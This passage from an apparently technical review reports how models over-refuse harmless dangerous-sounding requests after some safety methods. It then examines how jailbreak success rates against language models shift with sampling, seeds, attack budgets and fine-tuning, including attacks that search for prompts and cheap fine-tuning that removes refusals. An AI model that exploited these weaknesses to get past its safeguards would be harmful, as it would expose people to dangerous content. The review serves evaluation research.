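Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating requests at an ordinary temperature greatly increased ASR. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, ASR was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 100% according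 to a search for refusal phrases. One of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading.

The same model can easily have an ASR of 0% with one attempt and 50% with 100 attempts. Suppose 25 of the 50 requests each have a 1% chance of success and the rest have none. A tester who tries each request once has a 78% chance of seeing no harmful answers, while one who tries each request 100 times would get harmful answers to about 16 of the 25. Some of the actual requests must have been easier than that for the ASR to reach 50%.

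Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible. They also note that more sampling may produce more garbled text that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer. They did find incoherent responses that merely contained words from the request, which helps explain the 100% success rate. Many of the other successes appeared real when read manually, but the criteria for that reading were subjective.

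### Random seeds and changed verdicts

At temperatures above zero, a program picks each word using random numbers, and a starting value called the seed determines those numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer with another seed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often this changes a judge's verdict on the answer. He sent 876 plain harmful requests to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as the judge, sorted them into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

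The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one kind of verdict. Each of the first four columns compares the five seeds at one temperature, and the last compares all 20 responses.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
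| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Many of these changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. If the judge has only two categories, the average over the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% when they count as refusals. The changes are also more common for some subjects than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had unstable verdicts (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed), compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many copyright requests will therefore give less repeatable results than one without them.

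Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where rounding errors can still affect which word the model picks. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 18%. The outputs of commercial models can also vary at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two of Anthropic's models ten times each at this setting. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

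The judge also causes some of the instability. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of them the judge's verdicts differed. Those 9 are among the 81 requests whose verdicts changed at temperature zero, so the judge caused at least a ninth of the model's apparent instability at that setting. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

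The overall ASR can be stable even when individual verdicts are not, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 24% of requests are uncertain, about the highest figure in the table for a single temperature, and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the worst case for that share. With 876 requests, the ASR of a single run would usually fall within about 1.6 percentage points of its long-run average. With 100 requests, it would usually fall within about 5 points. Seeds are therefore a minor problem for the overall ASR in a large test but a serious one in a small test. Testers can check this by running the earlier checkpoint twice with different seeds and comparing the two ASRs.

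Larsen also asks how many responses per request a tester needs. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, and three responses matched it for about 95%. He recommends at least three per request. That advice suits tests of what a model usually does, but a majority verdict can miss the risk of misuse, since a model that refuses 17 times and complies 3 times counts as refusing. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses was fully compliant. For half of those 454, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

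### Refusal at high temperatures

Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1.0, his highest setting. He suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text, which the judge did not count as compliance, so the low rate may not reflect a safety benefit. He had switched off both top-k and top-p, which left even very unlikely words available.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, largely removed this problem by counting garbled responses separately. They tested seven open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 requests. For each model, they collected the requests it refused when it always picked the most likely word. They then sent these requests again, ten times each, at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

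At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the responses were coherent refusals. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, received a coherent answer other than a refusal at least once in ten attempts. At a temperature of 1.0, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase in percentage points, from 16.9% to 38.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest relative increase, almost fivefold, from 3.2% to 15.6%.

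If every refused request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each response, about 57% of requests would lose it at least once in ten responses. The actual shares are much lower, partly because some of the lost refusals were garbled text. The losses are probably also concentrated on a limited number of requests, which would again keep any-of-k ASR well below the upper limit derived in the worked calculations.

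The shares that Howard and colleagues report are not ASRs, because about half of their requests were ones that a model ought to answer, so some of the lost refusals were improvements. They also followed only requests that the model had refused at first, so they recorded changes away from refusal and missed most changes towards it. But their judges may have missed some lost refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand, and the judges agreed with the majority on 45. In the other five cases, the judges called the response a refusal and most of the researchers did not.

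These results show why the effect of temperature is hard to summarise. On Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, Larsen found unstable verdicts on 23.6% of requests, while Howard and colleagues found a lost refusal on 3.2%, even though they had twice as many responses to each request. Larsen also counted changes to and from partial answers, and his requests included the unstable copyright group. The decoding settings differed as well. Howard and colleagues used a method that excludes unlikely words, because with the model's usual settings their detector had flagged 70.5% of responses as garbled at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. To make a test repeatable, the tester therefore has to state the temperature, which words the program was allowed to choose from, and how the test treats garbled text.

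### Requiring repeated success

Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite of any-of-k ASR, a rule under which a jailbreak prompt counts only if all k checks find a harmful response. If $p$ is the chance of success in one check and the checks are independent, the chance of passing all of them is $p^k$. Averaged over requests (the bar stands for the average), this all-of-k ASR has limits that mirror those of any-of-k ASR:

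$$\bar p^{\,k}\;\le\;\overline{p^k}\;\le\;\bar p.$$

The choice between the two rules can reverse a retention comparison. In case A of the worked calculations, training raises any-of-10 ASR from 20% to 89%, but all-of-10 ASR falls from 20% to almost zero. Any-of-10 ASR is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs one harmful answer, while all-of-10 ASR is relevant for someone who wants a prompt that works every time, perhaps to share it.

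Monteuuis and colleagues tested four kinds of automated attack on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They report in the paper's summary that ASR fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. In their detailed results, ASR fell by 12 to 24 points between one check and ten. For an attack in which a second model refines the prompt, ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

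The drop in ASR over repeated checks reflects inconsistent verdicts from the judge, so it provides little evidence about how reliably the jailbreak prompts work on the model. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, and ten checks gave the same ASR as one. For an attack spread over several turns of conversation, the all-of-10 ASR was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at zero. The exact figures need caution because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the ASR of a single run by 10 points.

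Setting the judge's temperature to zero is an easy precaution in a retention comparison, since it removes most of this randomness from both rates. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, and a borderline answer may now get the same wrong verdict every time.

### Budgets and changes of rank

In the experiments so far, the attacker has repeated a prompt or a request. Other attacks use their attempts differently, so a larger budget helps some of them much more than others. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks by giving each the same number of calls to the model under test. It plotted ASR after every call, up to a limit of 100, and stopped attacking a request after the first success. Each point on such an ASR–budget curve is the any-of-k ASR for that number of calls.

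Two of the attacks swapped ranks on Llama 3.1 8B as the number of calls increased. One sends randomly altered versions of the request and ignores the answers, while the other uses a second language model to search for better prompts. The search attack led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but the random attack led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. With 200 requests in the test, the early lead of 17 points is well outside sampling error, but the final lead of 4.5 points is about as large as the margin of error if the two results are treated as independent. The search attack clearly lost its advantage, though it is less certain that the random attack overtook it.

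The results for other models matter more when comparing how well models keep their safety training. The table shows ASR after 100 calls, with the same judge scoring all results. The gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI.

| Model under test | Random alterations | Search by a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss, less resistant model | 92.0% | 58.0% |
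| gpt-oss, more resistant model | 71.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o looks safer than either gpt-oss model under random alterations, but much less safe than both under the search attack. If GPT-4o and a gpt-oss model were two releases of the same system, a tester using one attack would report an improvement and a tester using the other would report a serious loss, even with the same budget, requests and judge. He et al. suggest a reason when discussing a related attack, which chooses its next strategy based on the model's last answer. The gpt-oss models refuse in a very uniform way, so their refusals may give such an attack little useful information. Training that only changed the wording of refusals could then lower the ASR of attacks that adapt to them, while leaving other attacks as effective as before.

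A fixed attack can't use a large budget, but it can still reach a high ASR. He and colleagues also tested sets of five to eight fixed templates, sending each template once at temperature zero. Once every template has been sent, extra budget doesn't raise the ASR. One set of eight reached an average ASR of 90.7% across the five models, higher than most of the automated attacks reached with 100 calls.

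Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. A template-based attack had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt had an ASR of 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five responses, the template-based attack's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole fall. The experiment used only 50 requests, and nobody repeated it in full.

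Comparing ASR at a single attack budget can therefore mislead even when both checkpoints get the same budget. He and colleagues also report the average number of calls per request, counting 100 for every request that never succeeds. On Llama 3.1 8B this was 16.2 for the search attack and 27.4 for random alterations, so the search attack needed fewer calls on average, although its final ASR was lower. If a checkpoint became easier to break but its ASR at 100 calls was already near its maximum, the change would appear in the average number of calls and hardly at all in the final ASR.

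### Computation as a measure of effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the budget in arithmetic operations instead of calls. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words) takes about

$$C\approx 2NL$$

operations. An attempt with a template-based attack requires the model's response and the judge's verdict. A refinement attack adds a run of the attacker model. Each step of their gradient-based attack also tests 128 candidate prompts and computes a gradient, which costs about as much as 131 ordinary runs over a short text. They plot ASR against the average number of operations spent per request, and read off the amount at which ASR first reaches 50%. This is similar to SABER's Budget@$\tau$, with computation in place of attempts.

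The experiments covered ten models from three families. One family, Tulu 3 8B, is available at four stages of training, so its safety can be compared from one stage to the next. The base model has only been pre-trained. The next stages add supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives ASR after at most ten steps on 200 requests, averaged over ten seeds. The figures in brackets give the computation needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations.

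| Stage of Tulu 3 8B | Gradient-based | Refinement | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| Preference optimisation | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

The model was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning and became easier to attack with further training. This order held for all three kinds of attack, but the size of the later increases in ASR varied. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, ASR rose by 2 points for the gradient-based attack and by 23 for the template-based one. A developer who used only the gradient-based attack could reasonably conclude that this stage had left safety almost unchanged. Users normally receive the model from the final stage, so comparing only the base and released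 models would also miss that an intermediate checkpoint was safer. These results come from a single model family, and other training recipes may produce a different order.

Even the direction of change can depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. ASR fell from 98% to 75% for the refinement attack and from 86% to 83% for the template-based attack, but rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient-based attack. They conclude that this kind of safety training makes attacks harder overall, though that holds only for the first two attacks.

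When models differ in size, the computation an attack needs partly reflects that difference. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation even if the model is no better at refusing. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from running a larger model. This extra computation matters to an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power, but it is weak evidence about safety training.

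He et al. have other objections to measuring an attack's budget by computation. Outsiders usually don't know how much computation a closed model uses, but anyone can count calls. Providers also limit calls and may suspend an account after repeated harmful requests, so two attacks that use the same computation may carry very different risks of detection. Ehghaghi et al. argue that computation puts very different attacks on a common scale and can be converted into energy or money. Each argument seems right for a different kind of attacker. Someone attacking a commercial service has to worry about calls, while someone who has downloaded an open model has no provider to detect them and pays only for computation.

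The disagreement matters less for two checkpoints of the same model, because $N$ is the same for both, but the length $L$ can still change. If further training makes a model write longer answers, each attempt takes more computation, and the later checkpoint can look harder to attack even if it is no safer. Reporting both calls and computation would reveal this.

### Limits of the tested models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. The main evidence on decoding settings comes from Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Larsen tested nothing above 12 billion parameters and warns that larger models may behave differently. Howard and colleagues used newer models, but none above 27 billion. GPT-4o is the only closed model in the ASR–budget comparison described above, and it is no longer a leading model. A newer model might have a much smaller chance of failing on each attempt. The any-of-k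 formula would still apply to repeated independent attempts, but it could take far more than 100 of them to see a failure.

Commercial services also place filters around their models. Monteuuis and colleagues limited their jailbreak tests to open models partly because testing a commercial service would probably breach its terms, and partly because outsiders can't separate the randomness of the model from that of the hidden filters. Repeating a request may help an attacker less when there are filters, because a filter that reads only the request may block it every time, and a provider can notice someone who sends it 100 times. None of these experiments measured how much protection filters and monitoring give.

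The experiments also reveal little about how randomness and jailbreaks interact, because Larsen and the repeated-sampling tests on Llama 2 used only plain requests. A jailbreak could make verdicts less stable by bringing the model closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, or more stable by pushing it well past that boundary. Further training could also have either effect. Variation measured on the earlier checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to variation on the later one, particularly since fine-tuning can change how strongly a model responds to temperature.

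## Studies of models before and after fine-tuning

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can cause a model to lose some of its refusals even when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful content. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before, according to Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Qi and colleagues also found that someone could deliberately compromise GPT-3.5 with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, according to Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

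Many groups have since looked for ways to fine-tune a model without losing its safety training. They evaluate a method by comparing ASR before and after fine-tuning, then comparing the result with those of other methods. These comparisons are subject to all the noise found in tests of unchanged models. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, and it can also change a model's answers in ways that lead the judge to score them incorrectly.

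### How six studies measured retention

The Alssum and Guo studies, introduced earlier, both measured retention of safety training with plain harmful requests. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained models on four tasks in a row and tested them after each. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined how much the result depends on the test. The table compares these four studies with those of Fraser and Zhang. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's classifier for labeling text as safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench is a collection of 440 harmful requests with its own classifier.

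| Study | Harmful requests | Judge | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | AdvBench, DirectHarm, HEx-PHI | Llama Guard 3 | 1 reported |
| Bach and colleagues | AdvBench, HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 (for AdvBench) | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HEx-PHI | HarmBench classifier | 1 reported |
| Guo and colleagues | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 2 |
| Fraser and colleagues | SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench classifier | 5 |
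| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 requests from four collections | Llama Guard 3, SORRY-Bench classifier | 1 reported |

Only Fraser and colleagues give a sampling temperature where they describe their safety test. None of the groups mentions allowing several attempts at a plain request, so the figures appear to be attack success rates for a single attempt, mostly with unknown decoding settings.

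None of the six groups clearly reports running the same adaptive attack with the same budget on each checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They tested three models with eight kinds of jailbreak before and after fine-tuning on database code. Several of the jailbreaks were automated attacks that normally revise their prompts against the target. They do not say what budget they allowed, or whether they reran the attacks on each checkpoint or reused the prompts.

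The rise in attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning varied widely with the attack used. On Llama 3.1 8B, ASR rose from 1.5% to 28.5% for plain requests and by 16 to 63 percentage points for the jailbreaks. On Mistral 7B, one automated attack already had an ASR of 96.9% before fine-tuning, so its ASR could rise by only about 3 points, while that of another attack rose by 23.

### How much safety the models lost

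Three of the groups fine-tuned models only on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, Alssum and colleagues measured an ASR of 66.0% on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 7.6% and Vishnubhotla and colleagues 6.9%. The judges and requests differed, but the most important difference is probably the starting model. Alssum and colleagues took a model that had only been pre-trained, gave it their own safety training on 10,000 examples, and measured how much of that training survived fine-tuning. The other two groups started from the version that Meta had already trained for safety. The 66% may therefore overstate the ASR a customer would see after fine-tuning a commercial model.

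The training technique matters just as much. Four of the groups used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. The table gives ASR for Llama 3.1 8B, as released by Meta, after training on harmless examples from Alpaca.

| Training | No examples | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
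|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |

Harmless fine-tuning can leave safety intact when done using LoRA with 100 examples but weaken it when done using full fine-tuning, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for another. LoRA's protection also weakens as the training set grows, so a small trial run is a poor guide to how a large one will affect safety.

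Studies disagree on whether training for longer on the same data does more damage. Fraser and colleagues cite two early papers with opposite results. Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one pass over the data and five, while another group saw it rise. In Fraser and colleagues' own experiments, it rose or stayed level. Zhang and colleagues found that ASR kept rising up to 20 passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. These groups used different models, data and judges, so the disagreement can't be traced to any one of these differences.

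Safety training lost during fine-tuning can be easy to restore, at least as measured by attack success rate (ASR). Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. However, they tested the repaired models with plain requests and did not check whether the models resist jailbreaks as well as the originals did. A developer could therefore use this method to return ASR to 0% in a before-and-after comparison without restoring everything the original safety training provided.

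### Methods for keeping safety

Alssum and colleagues adapted six methods from continual learning. They recommend dark experience replay (DER), which stores a small set $\mathcal B$ of safety examples together with $z$, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, the model minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{user}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal B}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big].$$

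The first term is the ordinary error on the customer's data. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's scores on the safety examples move further from the stored ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Other methods protect safety in different ways:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the safety training.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal state on the customer's data close to that of the safety-trained model.
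- Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) checks each update against stored safety examples and removes the part that would increase the error on them.
- Lisa, an earlier method, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data.
- SafeInstr, also an earlier method, mixes safety examples into the customer's data.

The table gives ASR on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the three collections of requests. In the last three columns, 10% of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers. A dash marks combinations missing from the main results.

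| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| Lisa | – | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
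| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

LwF has exactly the same three ASRs with 10% harmful data as with none, which suggests a copying error. Its ASR on the maths task was 55.6% with 20% harmful data, which also casts some doubt on the 10% results.

A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses too much. Alssum and colleagues tested the models trained on partly harmful data with harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training on maths, the ordinary model refused 1.3% of them, the LwF model 3.0%, the DER model 14.4% and the Lisa model 18.0%. DER and Lisa had slightly lower ASRs than LwF on this task, but ASR does not count the harmless requests they refused.

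Zhang and colleagues propose a method that resembles A-GEM but needs only one safety example. At each step they compute two gradients, the directions in which the parameters should move to improve the task and to improve the refusal. If the two conflict, they take the roughly ten strongest directions $U$ of the safety gradient and remove them from the task gradient $G$:

$$G' = G-UU^{\top}G.$$

Llama 3.1 8B started with an ASR of 1.5%. After five passes over 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 95.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9% with this method. On harmless data, the method sometimes made a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Mistral 7B started with an ASR of 23.6%, and training on maths left it at 29.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8% with the method. If the method were compared only with ordinary fine-tuning, the whole 28-point gap would be counted as retained safety, although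 about 22 points of it are safety the model didn't have before.

Bach and colleagues fine-tune only on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest in size to the median. On Qwen2.5 7B, this method gave an ASR of 10.2% on AdvBench, compared with 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both figures are averages over the four checkpoints in the sequence of tasks. Users would normally receive only the last checkpoint, and an average can hide a sharp loss of safety at the end.

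### Variation between training runs

Fraser and colleagues tested how much results vary when the same training is repeated. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, separately on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect, for example, the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment added 50. Their harmfulness score is the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfils, so it is an ASR for plain requests.

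The most extreme case was Llama after four passes over Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another on the same data, settings and test. Random sampling of the answers contributed to this difference because the temperature was 0.7, but scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero. When Fraser and colleagues measured a single checkpoint five times, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

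Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a team with a single training run could have found the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on Mistral's score. A temperature correction derived from one model may therefore be wrong for another.

In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less damage than training on the original answers, and the first pass over the Dolly questions even lowered the harmfulness score. The fine-tuning process was nearly the same in both cases, so most of the harm seems to come from answers whose content or format is new to the model. As a control, a team that wants to know whether a rise in ASR comes from its data can train a second copy of the model on the model's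 own answers to the same questions.

The paper describes both original models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pre-trained versions. If the experiment started from those, the models had little refusal behavior to lose, and the results are better evidence about noise than about whether models keep their safety training.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score fell. OpenAI's training log listed a safety evaluation, so the company may have added safeguards during or after the training. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten requests in SORRY-Bench, so the researchers finished the experiment without them.

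### Benchmarks that reverse the verdict

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four combinations of LoRA settings and five passes each. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 requests from four collections:

- all 440 requests from SORRY-Bench
- 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, which covers 14 categories of risk
- 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, a selection of requests that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful in intent
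- 200 from XSTest, a test whose other half consists of harmless lookalikes

After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench and less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge for both. SORRY-Bench includes many borderline subjects, such as unqualified medical or legal advice, while BeaverTails-Intent leaves out requests that could be innocent. Fine-tuning may have made the model more careful with borderline requests and less careful with unambiguous ones, but the researchers did not test this. If so, both results are correct, and a single ASR over all 1,840 requests mostly reflects how many of each kind the test contains.

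A similar conflict appears in the results of Guo and colleagues. They gave a released model extra safety training on about 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones. On HEx-PHI, the result looked far less safe than the released model. For Llama the ASRs were 59.6% and 6.2%, and for Qwen 67.5% and 7.3%. On another benchmark, StrongReject, the ASRs were about equal, at 53.0% and 55.2%. On WildChat, a third benchmark where a higher score means a safer model, the fine-tuned model scored 27.0 and the released one 16.0. (The paper does not name the model for the last two benchmarks.)

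Guo and colleagues use these results to show that safety falls after harmless fine-tuning on every benchmark, which is true compared with their own safety-trained model. A customer may care more about whether the final model is safer than the one the company released, and that comparison has a different result on each of the three benchmarks.

The definition of harm can have the same effect as the choice of requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to score whether responses from the models trained on Alpaca were unsafe, and the SORRY-Bench classifier to score whether they complied with the request. Compliance was generally higher, because a model can answer a harmful request with harmless advice. The two scores agreed more closely for the larger models. For Llama 3.2 1B, they often moved in opposite directions, and harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while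 compliance rose overall.

Fraser and colleagues found a related difference in the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers clearly more toxic. Llama complied with more requests after further training, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. A test that records only compliance would miss this difference. For small models, many of the extra answers counted as successful attacks may contain little that could hurt anyone.

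### Incoherent answers that count as unsafe

Some of the largest increases in harmfulness that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured were partly errors by the judge. Two of their datasets, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions), train a model to give very short answers. After training on ARC, the most accurate checkpoint of Qwen3 8B had a harmfulness rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8%. For Qwen3 4B, the rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

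When the researchers read the answers, they found that some checkpoints had overfitted to the test format and replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data. The replies were too short to help anyone commit a crime, so these labels reflected a loss of capability rather than safety.

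Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside ASR to detect this problem. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a second language model, and in their study it rose together with the harmfulness rate. Training a model on one-letter answers changes a judge's error rates in an obvious way, but a smaller change of style could affect them without anyone noticing.

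When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B only on the Dolly examples with the largest gradients, ASR was 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples near the median. They conclude that large gradients undo safety training, but answer length may also affect the result. The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification tasks. Some of the extra "attacks" could therefore be terse replies that Llama Guard 3, their judge, misclassified. The effect might be small, since Dolly's short answers are more varied than single letters, but someone would need to read the flagged responses to find out.

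Short answers can also make ASR misleadingly low. After Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to label film reviews as positive or negative, its ASR as judged by Llama Guard 3 was 6.2%, compared with 66.0% after training on maths. The model may have kept its refusals, but it may also have answered some harmful requests with a useless label that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe.

### SafeLoRA and the choice of checkpoint

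SafeLoRA is a widely cited method for repairing a model after LoRA training. It subtracts the parameters of the pre-trained model from those of the safety-trained one and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If a LoRA update departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. The method needs no safety data or further training.

Alssum and colleagues found SafeLoRA weak when 10% of the customer's data was harmful. With SafeLoRA, the attack success rate was 24.4% after fine-tuning on maths, 35.5% after code and 72.4% after sentiment analysis, where ordinary fine-tuning gave 78.3%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only harmless data and found SafeLoRA more useful, especially on Llama models, though it usually lowered accuracy somewhat. On Qwen3 8B trained on science questions, it lowered accuracy and made the model less safe.

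The benefit of SafeLoRA also depends on which checkpoint the researchers pick. For each of 16 combinations of model and dataset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint and two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the most accurate and the least harmful. The least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint had a lower harmfulness rate than the ordinary LoRA checkpoint in 15 combinations. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, chosen by the same rule as the ordinary one, had a lower rate in 11 and a higher rate in 5.

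Part of that difference reflects a real trade-off between safety and accuracy. But picking the lowest of many noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints were equally safe and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest score would on average be almost 2 points below the true rate. A fair test would use one set of harmful requests to choose the checkpoint and another to measure its attack success rate.

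The gain in safety can come with a large loss of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmfulness rate of 6.9% after ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K. The least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint had an accuracy of 49.7% and a harmfulness rate of 2.5%, while the most accurate one had an accuracy of 67.8% and a harmfulness rate of 3.2%.

### Which differences exceed the noise

Before-and-after studies can still establish some results despite this variation, because some effects are much larger than any of the differences between seeds. No plausible choice of seed, temperature or benchmark would make these effects disappear. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful examples for five passes. ASR rose from 1.5% to 95.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% on Mistral 7B and from 12.1% to 98.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 for a clear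 refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the average was above 4.8 for all three. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which harmful training data cut the refusal rate of several models from 100% to about 1%.

Comparisons between mitigation methods often involve much smaller differences. A rough estimate of the noise comes from Fraser's most extreme case. Five random values from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points implies a standard deviation $s$ of about 4 points between training runs. Bach and colleagues report the spread of their HarmBench results for six methods, with three seeds each, and pooling the six also gives about 4 points. If each method has $r$ training runs, the difference between two average ASRs should exceed about

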